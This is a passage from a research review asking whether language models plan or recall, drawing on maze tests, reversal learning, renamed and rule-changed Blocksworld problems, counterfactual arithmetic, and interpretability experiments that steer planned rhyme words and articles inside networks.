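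Distance was a clearer obstacle. GPT-4 nearly always found one-step routes but only about half of three-step routes. On maps with dense clusters, the models invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most 10 per cent of runs at higher temperatures. It could list which places were connected, so it had the single steps of an action model, but it could not reliably join them into a route.

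Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models succeeded only on simpler tasks "where route memorization was sufficient". In the six-room example, the prompt gives both routes in full, so a model can copy one and change a single step. The prompts for the clustered maps give only individual connections, so the model has to build the route itself.

The routes are in the prompt, not in the training text, so this is not recall of a script. Momennejad and colleagues based their prompts on experiments that had used videos or pictures, partly to avoid material the models had already read. They also asked GPT-4 to explain one of these experiments and draw its map, and it could not. CogEval is therefore better evidence of whether the models of 2023 could plan than of what they remembered from training.

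When the researchers added a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompts, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's scores on ordinary shortcuts both rose from just over 0.5 to 1.00. The same request did not help GPT-4 on shortcuts through a teleportation portal. Instructions to search the map systematically helped GPT-4 with some clustered maps, but hardly at all with paths between clusters.

### When every change calls for a new answer

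In the six-room example, room 2 is the best choice at first, and room 1 is best after either change. A model that switched doors whenever anything changed would pass both tests without tracing a route. In a common experiment with people, used in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learn two sequences of pictures that end in different rewards. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the final pictures, and both swaps also reverse which sequence is better to start.

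The simplest version of this strategy, always moving from room 2 to room 1, would fail on CogEval's other tasks. In the printed shortcut and detour examples, the best choice is usually a new room 7, and in the portal example it is to go straight to room 6. But a slightly better rule, to take a new door if there is one and otherwise switch, would pass every printed example except the portal. Blind switching should work less well on maps with more choices.

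CogEval describes every task that changes the rewards or the map as requiring a new route or policy. Like PlaSma, it therefore lacks a control in which something changes but the best answer stays the same. For example, room 2 would still be the best choice if the chest in room 5 went from $10 to $20, or if the door of room 3 now led to an empty room.

### A map in the prompt

The comparison with rats is also imperfect because animals learn a maze by moving through it and meet the change only where it occurs. The experiment therefore tests whether they use what they learned there when making their first choice in the maze. A language model gets the old map and the change in the same prompt and answers after processing both, so it may never have assigned room 1 a value that the change could make outdated.

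Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider the prompts adequate because the model still has to identify the goal and infer a route to it. The rewired doors do require the model to combine two connections, at least one of them new, which tests whether it can use an action model stated in the prompt. They don't test whether it would give up a routine acquired in training.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines an experiment closer to the one with rats. A language-model agent would first learn from rewards which action leads to which outcome. The researchers would then devalue one outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless or by setting its reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase. The paper warns that such a simple task has many possible solutions, so the agent's choices alone reveal little about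 how it makes them, and the proposed experiment therefore also relies on interventions.

A test in *Latent learning* (2025) also separates learning from the change of goal. It follows the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats explored a maze without any reward and later took the shortest route to newly placed food. In training, an agent has to find 15 of the 20 objects in each simulated maze, and it passes the other five many times without ever having them as goals. In the test, it has to find those five. It could work out the new routes from a usable map, but not from stored routes to its old goals alone. *Latent learning* argues that to reuse its experience this flexibly, an agent needs a memory of particular episodes as well as the knowledge that training builds into its network.

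### Mazes in 2026

Newer models do far better on mazes than GPT-4 did on CogEval's clustered maps, at least when they can reason at length before answering. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested 19 model configurations on pictures of computer-generated mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 and GPT-5.4 solved 91. Without extra reasoning, every configuration scored between 2 and 15 per cent.

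The models usually turned the picture into a grid of text and then listed possible paths step by step. Each solved maze took between 1,096 and 22,818 tokens. The models returned to this method even when instructed not to build a grid or search it. The method takes more tokens as mazes grow, and on very hard mazes of 20 by 20 cells, GPT-5.5 at medium effort reached its token limit and solved only four out of ten.

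Rodríguez Salgado calls the high scores misleading, because people solve such mazes quickly and the models solve them by brute force. That is a fair objection to the idea that the models see a maze as people do. But the models list paths from the present position, check which moves the walls allow and stop at the goal, which is planning in the sense used here. They may well have learned this search procedure from textbooks. They still have to work out the route through a new maze, because no stored sequence of moves would fit.

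The way a maze is written out greatly affects how well some smaller models solve it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes mazes presented as text, and the project's results page, *SpatialBench*, compares two formats. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent of five-by-five mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 34 per cent when it showed a grid of characters. Many of the failures on grids may come from misreading the maze, because the model has to work out the possible moves that the list states directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the mazes without step-by-step reasoning and 78 per cent with it.

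In the same project, models were asked four questions about one maze, the last identical to the first. They worked out the answer again instead of reusing it. This is inefficient, but it isn't evidence against planning, because a model that can find the answer from the map doesn't need to remember it.

Tests in new mazes do not repeat the rewired-doors test, because the agent has no old route to abandon. An experiment with keys comes closer to showing the influence of familiar associations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it succeeded every time. Its success could reflect either planning or recall, because fetching a key for a locked door is one of the most common scripts in games.

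The researchers therefore included grids with a useless object that looked like a goal. These objects systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully override this association. If so, the association may also explain part of the perfect score with the locked door. The useless object serves as the kind of control that CogEval lacked, since an agent that planned would ignore it.

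Models that generate video have more trouble with detours. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested such models on mazes in which the goal is close by but the only open path is long. Attempts succeeded 29 per cent of the time on four-by-four grids with an eight-step detour, and never on six-by-six grids with a 12-step detour. In 80 per cent of the failures on the smaller grids, the video showed the goal sliding towards the traveller. Like EA-WM's robot videos, this result is only indirect evidence about language models.

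### Rewards that swap sides

Reversal learning tests whether a learner gives up an old choice. One of two options gives a reward more often until the odds change without warning. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 250 times. They ran this task 200 times per model for each of two schedules. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. The better planet won 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, except in some periods when both won half the time.

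The prompt warned that the odds could change and listed all earlier choices and their outcomes. The models had to answer with a single letter. The table shows their results when the changes came in random order, alongside human results.

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old choice after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
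| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |

The models kept to their old choices much longer than people did, rather like overtrained rats. DeepSeek's average of 27 trials probably overstates the problem, because the odds changed at least every 16 trials. The average must therefore include trials after a further change, when the old choice may have become the better one again.

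Despite its persistence, Gemini won almost as often as people did, and in the 20 trials after a reversal it gave up fewer expected coins (317, compared with 354 for people). Staying after a loss often makes sense because even the better planet loses one time in five.

The test has little bearing on planning, because each choice is a single step. A program that kept a running average for each planet could do well without planning, and a model that can plan might do badly because it gives losses too little weight. The test does show that current models can keep making a choice after the evidence for it is gone, at least when they answer without reasoning first. This tendency could also make a model that can plan fail a route test.

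### Networks trained to navigate

Researchers can control what small networks learn and then examine how the networks navigate. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 on grids, one to predict the steps of random walks and another to produce the shortest paths to goals.

The network trained on random walks developed something like a map. By its middle layers, it had switched from using the record of earlier directions to using a stored position. The network trained to reach goals relied on those directions in every layer. When the researchers trained the goal network further on random walks, the resulting hybrid handled new cases better, according to *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, but it kept the method that depended on the path.

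A network can therefore learn to reach goals without forming a map that would let it adapt easily to a changed route. The other network's map doesn't prove that the network plans either, since it only predicted wandering and had no goal to reach.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) combined exploration and goals in a setup closer to Tolman's experiments. Its transformer received a record of exploration in each new environment and had to infer how to reach a goal there. Because the environments were new, it could not have stored the routes during training. It learned to represent the structure of the environment and retrieved memories from the exploration when choosing a move. It still used recall, but it recalled separate experiences that it could use to reach a new goal.

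## Planning problems with new names or new rules

AntGPT and PlaSma relied on language models' own knowledge of what actions do. A formal planning problem includes the whole action model in the prompt, so solving it takes no outside knowledge and a program can check the answer. Researchers can then rename everything in the problem without changing its structure, or keep the familiar words and change what the actions do.

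### Stacking blocks

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "the red block is on the blue block". Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which are the facts it requires. Its effects are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

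$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A plan is valid if each action is possible at the point when it is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, a formal language that planning programs can read, and some translate them into English for language models.

Blocksworld is a popular family of such problems, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four blocks. The red block starts on the blue one, the yellow block starts on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps.

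| Step | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2. Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table with nothing on top; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4. Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red has nothing on top | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

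A program called VAL checks a plan by simulating it step by step. If the plan left out step 2, VAL would reject it at step 3, because the hand would still be holding the yellow block. VAL catches every impossible step, including those that PlaSma's human raters could overlook.

VAL accepts any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps. GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps. After putting yellow on the table, it took red off blue and put red on the table too, which the goal did not require. Then it stacked orange on red. PlanBench has a separate task for finding an optimal plan, and others for spotting a faulty plan, reusing an old one and replanning after an unexpected change.

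Valmeekam and colleagues built the benchmark because success on everyday tasks could come from either planning or retrieval. Blocksworld does not fully remove that problem, because people have written a great deal about blocks, stacks and hands, and a language model could draw on that text even when the prompt states every rule.

### Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench therefore includes versions with different names. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". A further version uses random strings of letters and digits. The structure stays the same, so a planning program finds a renamed problem exactly as easy as the original. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.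 (A domain is a family of problems with the same actions, such as Blocksworld.)

Early models were not fine-tuned on the new names, as Llama 2 was on AntGPT's shuffled labels, and they almost always failed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With no solved example in the prompt, it solved 210 under the normal names, one under the misleading names and none under the random strings. They also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 solved theirs. They concluded that GPT-4's successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since reasoning should still work when the names change. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads this line of work at Arizona State University, and his colleagues call this process approximate retrieval.

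Another experiment in the same study supports their view. LPG is a planning program that starts from a draft plan and repairs its flaws. With normal names, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. With misleading names, GPT-4's drafts didn't help, and LPG needed 16.1 steps. The researchers compare this setup to CHEF, because GPT-4 retrieves a rough plan and LPG adapts it. Without the familiar words, GPT-4 seems to have had no useful plan to retrieve.

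Feedback did not make up for the missing words either. The researchers took 50 ordinary problems and 50 renamed ones that GPT-4 had failed, and gave it VAL's feedback on its mistakes up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of the renamed ones.

A weak planner might also fail under these conditions, because it has to keep track of unfamiliar words as well as blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested this by telling GPT-4 which ordinary term each strange one stood for. If vocabulary were the only obstacle, GPT-4 should have scored close to its usual 35 per cent, but it scored only 10 per cent. It apparently could not translate the problem, solve it and translate the solution back in one answer. This limitation could affect both systems that plan and systems that retrieve.

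Up to September 2024, no ordinary language model in the comparison solved as many as 5 per cent of the Mystery problems, although the best solved 63 per cent of the original problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, then solved 97.8 per cent of the originals, 52.8 per cent with misleading names and 37.3 per cent with random strings. The random-string prompts also gave the problems in PDDL instead of English, so the names alone may not explain the lowest score.

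Valmeekam and colleagues call o1 an approximate reasoner and found clear limits to its reasoning. It solved 24 per cent of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. They also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a goal condition that conflicted with the others. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. This second test is useful for studying recall because a system that retrieves plausible plans will always produce one, while a system that tracks the effects of actions may detect that no plan works.

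### 360 new problems

Models have improved a lot since then. In the 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Besides stacking blocks, the tasks include running a lift, pushing boxes around a warehouse, delivering packages, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Many of the problems are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks.

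Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use other programs. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the test again. VAL checked all the plans. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| System | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
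| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the problems with normal names than Scorpion Maidu did. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini solved only three fewer.

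The old inference still looks reasonable for GPT-4.1, since its whole score depended on the names. It doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94 per cent of its score without them. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fall in between, losing 26 and 41 per cent of their scores.

Familiar names seem to save even Gemini 3.1 Pro some work. It wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may be why it failed some of them. The small differences in results are less certain because each model tried each problem only once. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery problems with random strings than with normal names, and there is no obvious reason why random strings would help.

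Renaming replaces the words in a problem, but a model might still recognise its structure. Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even when the names were random strings, it consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. For instance, it worked out that a grid with objects to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban, and it could then have drawn on anything it had read about that game.

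| Domains, as renamed | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't. If its scores had depended on recognition, it should have lost many more in the second group. GPT-5 lost 30 of its 73 solved problems in the first group and 23 of 132 in the second. That also counts against the idea, although GPT-5 may not have recognised the same domains as Gemini.

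A model could still treat a problem as a familiar type without naming it. The domains also differ in how much planning they require. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the actions repeat, as in making one sandwich after another. Once a model has worked out how to serve one child, it can do nearly the same for the rest. Gemini solved 40 of the 45 renamed sandwich problems but only 15 of the 45 in which several planetary rovers must share the work of taking samples and pictures. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the rover problems.

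*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a second comparison, on 100 smaller Blocksworld problems, in which placeholders such as "object1" and "action3" replaced the normal names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98 problems with normal names and 88 with placeholders. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 92 to 33, even when set to reason before answering.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 only had to translate the renamed problems into PDDL for a planning program to solve, all 100 came out right. Its failures were therefore not caused by misunderstanding the renamed rules. It could state the action model correctly but, without familiar words, often could not use it to find a plan. A model in FactCheck also had the knowledge it needed but did not always apply it.

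### Sums in base nine

A stored solution still works in a renamed problem if the model can match the new names to the old ones, but changing the rules can make that solution wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) developed this method of changing the rules in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, using 11 tasks that include arithmetic, programming, logic, drawing and chess. Each task has a usual version and an altered one that requires the same kind of reasoning but has different answers. They call the altered versions "counterfactual", a term that also has other meanings.

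Addition in base nine is the simplest case. In base ten, 27 + 46 is 73. In base nine, 7 + 6 makes one nine and four left over, so the answer is 74. Someone who understands carrying can adapt to the new base, but someone who has only memorised base-ten sums will answer 73. GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base ten and 23 per cent right in base nine. When asked to think step by step, it got 98 per cent right in base ten and 39 per cent in base nine.

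A model could also fail because it misinterpreted the new rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. For example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly, so it usually interpreted base nine correctly but still could not add in it reliably.

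The chess task is closer to planning because, as in a plan, each move has to be possible in the position that the earlier moves produced. The model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, either from the normal starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right 88 per cent of the time for normal chess and 54 per cent for the altered game, where guessing would give 50. It always answered correctly when asked where the swapped pieces started, so knowing the starting position was evidently not enough to follow the game from there.

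GPT-4 seems to add more accurately in bases it has had more practice with. Without step-by-step reasoning, it got 82 per cent of sums right in base eight and 63 per cent in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 38 per cent in base 11. If it had applied one general method of addition, bases nine and 11 should have been about as easy as eight and 16. But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base nine rose from 39 to 88 per cent.

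Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in language models. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, and whatever made the usual version harder, such as longer numbers, tended to make the altered version harder too. Both results suggest that the models process the two versions in partly the same way.

They also distinguish deep changes from superficial ones. A new number base is a deep change because it affects the calculation itself. Changing "dogs" to "headphones" in a logic puzzle makes the premises absurd, but the change is superficial because a model could change the word back and solve the familiar puzzle. Mystery Blocksworld is also superficial in this sense, even though early models failed at it.

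None of the study's 11 tasks involves producing a plan, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence on whether models plan. Its results also date from 2023, but *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) suggests that later training did not solve the problem for small models. It tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The larger model scored 74.8 per cent on a balanced test set and 41.2 per cent on problems with rules that contradict known facts. The smaller one fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Results from models of this size are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

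### One extra sentence

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called CoPE to test formal planning under changed rules. They wrote 100 single-sentence constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for a game in which a player walks through a house to find a coin, and paired each with a suitable problem. There are four kinds of constraint. In the example below, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the original goal is to put the blue block on the red one.

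| What the sentence changes | Sentence, in short | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Move red to the table, then blue onto red |
| The initial state | All three blocks are on the table | Move blue onto red |
| The goal | You want all three blocks on the table | Move red to the table |
| The order of actions | After moving red, move yellow at once | Move red to the table, pick yellow up and put it down, then move blue onto red |
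| The states allowed | No stack may ever have more than one block | None exists |

The sentence about moving yellow resembles the locked cupboard in the kitchen example. Lifting the yellow block and putting it back otherwise achieves nothing, so no ordinary solution would include it, but the usual plan fails without it. The last two rows of the table count as rule changes, and the row about wanting all three blocks on the table counts as a goal change.

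The next table gives the percentage of problems that three reasoning models solved without and with a constraint, when they wrote the plan themselves.

| Problems | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 15 blocks | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 92 → 48 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97 → 42 | 44 → 31 | 68 → 25 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 88 → 25 | 24 → 15 | 33 → 12 |
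| Finding a coin | 93 → 57 | 89 → 49 | 84 → 48 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by about two fifths on the ordinary problems, more than half on the problems with 50 blocks, and nearly three quarters on the renamed ones. Without the constraint, Gemini handled 50 blocks or new names well.

Recall would explain a drop like this, since a model that reproduced the usual plan would ignore the extra sentence. But the drop could also have other causes. Some constraints contradict the rest of the prompt. If the problem states that red is on blue and the next sentence puts all the blocks on the table, the prompt doesn't say that the second statement replaces the first. Some of the constrained problems have no solution, and o1's results showed that a model will readily write a plan anyway. Other problems need longer plans.

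CoPE has no comprehension check like the one for base nine, but another part of the study serves much the same purpose. When Gemini 3 Flash translated the problem and the constraint into PDDL and a planning program found the plan, the score fell from 97 to 60 on the ordinary problems, almost exactly as it did when Gemini planned by itself. The planning program does not recall scripts, so that loss must have come from the translation. When Gemini wrote the standard problem first and then edited it to add the constraint, it scored 74. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in working out how the constraint changes the rules, before any planning starts.

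Recall could also affect the translation. Blocksworld has a standard PDDL description that is decades old, and a model could write it down from memory and leave out the new rule. This is different from recalling a memorized plan, and we cannot tell from the overall scores which of the two held the models back.

Some constraints also don't test whether the model accounts for them. One published example has seven blocks and forbids stacking block 1 on block 2. The goal puts block 1 on block 6, and the obvious plan moves block 1 to the table first, so a model that ignored the constraint would pass. Conditions that should change nothing are a useful control, as in CoRE's stories, but only if researchers score them separately.

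The wrong answers would be more informative than the total score. For each constraint that rules out the usual plan, one could count how often the model gives exactly that plan. A high count would be evidence of recall. A plan that follows the new constraint but tries to lift a block with another on top would be evidence of a planning mistake. Huang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error, and of plans given for problems that have no solution.

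### Strategies learned from text

If a model still solves a problem after its terms are renamed, that rules out the simplest kind of recall by goal, in which words such as "block" and "stack" prompt the steps. The model may still have recognised the structure and used a method it already knew. Success after a rule change that makes the usual plan fail, as with the locked cupboard, is stronger evidence of planning because it also rules out repeating a stored plan unchanged.

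Verbatim recall is not a serious explanation for the results on the 360 problems, because Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems and many of the valid plans have more than 200 steps. One of GPT-5's valid plans has 1,729 steps. A more plausible alternative to planning is that the models learned general strategies from text.

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks the goal requires. This always works. With $n$ blocks it takes at most $4(n-1)$ actions, because each block except the bottom one may need two actions to come down and two to go back up. The strategy requires no search among alternatives, which helps explain how a language model can handle hundreds of blocks. GPT-4's six-step plan for the four blocks followed the same pattern, though one plan doesn't show that GPT-4 was using the strategy.

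This strategy, like the search procedure that models used on mazes, is not a script, because it gives no steps until the model applies it to a particular arrangement of blocks. The model still has to find out which block is on top, keep track of what has moved and build each stack from the bottom. To do this, it uses the situation, the goal and at least part of an action model.

Still, whoever devised the strategy did some of the planning in advance by working out from the rules that a block on the table can never get in the way. A model that follows the strategy can rely on this without checking it. Renaming does not test whether a model is doing so, because the strategy works under any names once the model recognises the structure.

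A rule change can help distinguish a model that plans from one that recalls a familiar strategy. If the table in the four-block example had room for only three blocks, GPT-4's plan would fail because it puts red on the table when yellow, blue and orange are already there. The four-step plan would still work, since it never has more than three blocks on the table. A model that kept to the familiar strategy would therefore fail, while one that checked its steps against the new rule could find the shorter plan.

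## Changing the planned word inside a network

Researchers often can't tell from a finished plan alone how a model arrived at it. They can also find the activity inside the network that represents the goal, change it, and see whether the steps leading to the goal change too. So far they have mostly done this with words, where the goal might be the last word of a line of verse and the steps are the words before it.

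Much of this research uses "planning" for any case in which a model prepares for a later word. This is a weaker sense of the word than planning with an action model. A planning representation is internal activity that stands for a later output and causes the model to prepare for it, and a model could have one while still recalling a stock phrase.

### Finding a word inside a network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the numbers at each position. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations.

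Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate a block of neurons using far more units, of which only a few are active at once. From the block's input $h$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\tilde{h}'$ approximates the block's output and each entry of $z$ is a feature. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes more likely. They can then set it to zero, make it negative to suppress it, multiply it to boost it, or switch on a feature that the text did not activate. The rest of the network runs as usual.

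Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a question that a model could answer by recall or by combining two facts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas that linked the features for Dallas to those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step, but a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin also contributed to its original answer.

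### A rabbit at the end of the line

In the poetry experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model wrote such a line word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

Instead, they found important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these made the matching last words more likely. The researchers then made several changes:

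- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The same change at other positions had no effect.
- When they traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features had promoted it, through features that are active before phrases such as "like a".
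- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

This changes the goal inside the model while the prompt stays the same, so the wording of a new goal cannot explain the result. The words before the rhyme often changed to fit the new rhyme word, too. One poem began with a silver moon, and its second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

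But the 70 per cent figure is based only on last words, and some of the successes involve little preparation. A couplet about a bot named Claude "whose responses were never flawed" became one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The evidence that the model writes towards its target therefore comes mainly from the detailed examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always prepare a rhyme. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

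The experiment shows more than AntGPT's goal changes did, because Claude arrived at "rabbit" without being given it as a goal, and used the word before writing it. How it got from that word to the rest of the line is less clear. Comparisons with hungry animals are common in English, so "rabbit" might have picked out a familiar pattern, much as a goal picks out a script in recall by goal.

### A definition with two conditions

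In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out. Their definition requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions. The forward condition is that the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea, and not just as the next token. The backward condition is that the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

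Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the forward condition. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the backward condition would probably fail.

The choice between "a" and "an" gives a simple test of both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. The score, called recall, is the share of cases needing a given word in which the model wrote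 that word. The term does not refer to memory here.

They used a similar test for verbs. If there were five dogs and four went away, the model should write "is" before "1". The table shows how five Qwen-3 models did on the less common word in each test.

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero | Very low |
| 4 billion | Low to middling | Just below chance |
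| 8 billion | Higher, but below the largest model's | Perfect |
| 14 billion | Above 80 per cent | Perfect |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so their failures with "is" were not caused by bad arithmetic. The models could work out the number when they reached its place in the sentence, but they did not use it in time to choose the verb.

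The researchers then looked for features that represented the coming noun and were already active at the end of the prompt. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had correctly predicted it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed to predict it. Neither change had much effect on "a", which makes sense because "a" is the usual article, so the coming noun should matter mainly when the model has to produce "an" instead. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

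One objection is that an "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as ones for choosing an article. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer that "is 1 dog left" is an unlikely unit, and that the models also prepare for the number in that phrase.

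The models did not have a general ability to prepare for nouns. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", few features for the upcoming noun were active, and changing them had little effect. Even where the models succeeded, the preparation covered only a word or so.

### Words that change without leading anywhere

Rhyming couplets require a model to prepare further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It seemed to start the second line with little preparation. As that line neared its end, features that detect this directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to match.

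To change the rhyme, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the forward condition. The words before the rhyme also changed, and changed more than when the researchers reran the model with random sampling.

The backward condition also requires the new words to lead towards the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the changed one, then had the model complete each while they still boosted the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines. Changing the goal had changed the words before the rhyme, but those words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

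The larger models sometimes prepared for a short phrase. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in children's stories, the outputs included suitable phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even for the largest model, only about 10 per cent of outputs made sense, contained the chosen word and prepared for it.

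Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They needed no transcoder. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and added the difference to a new line:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}).$$

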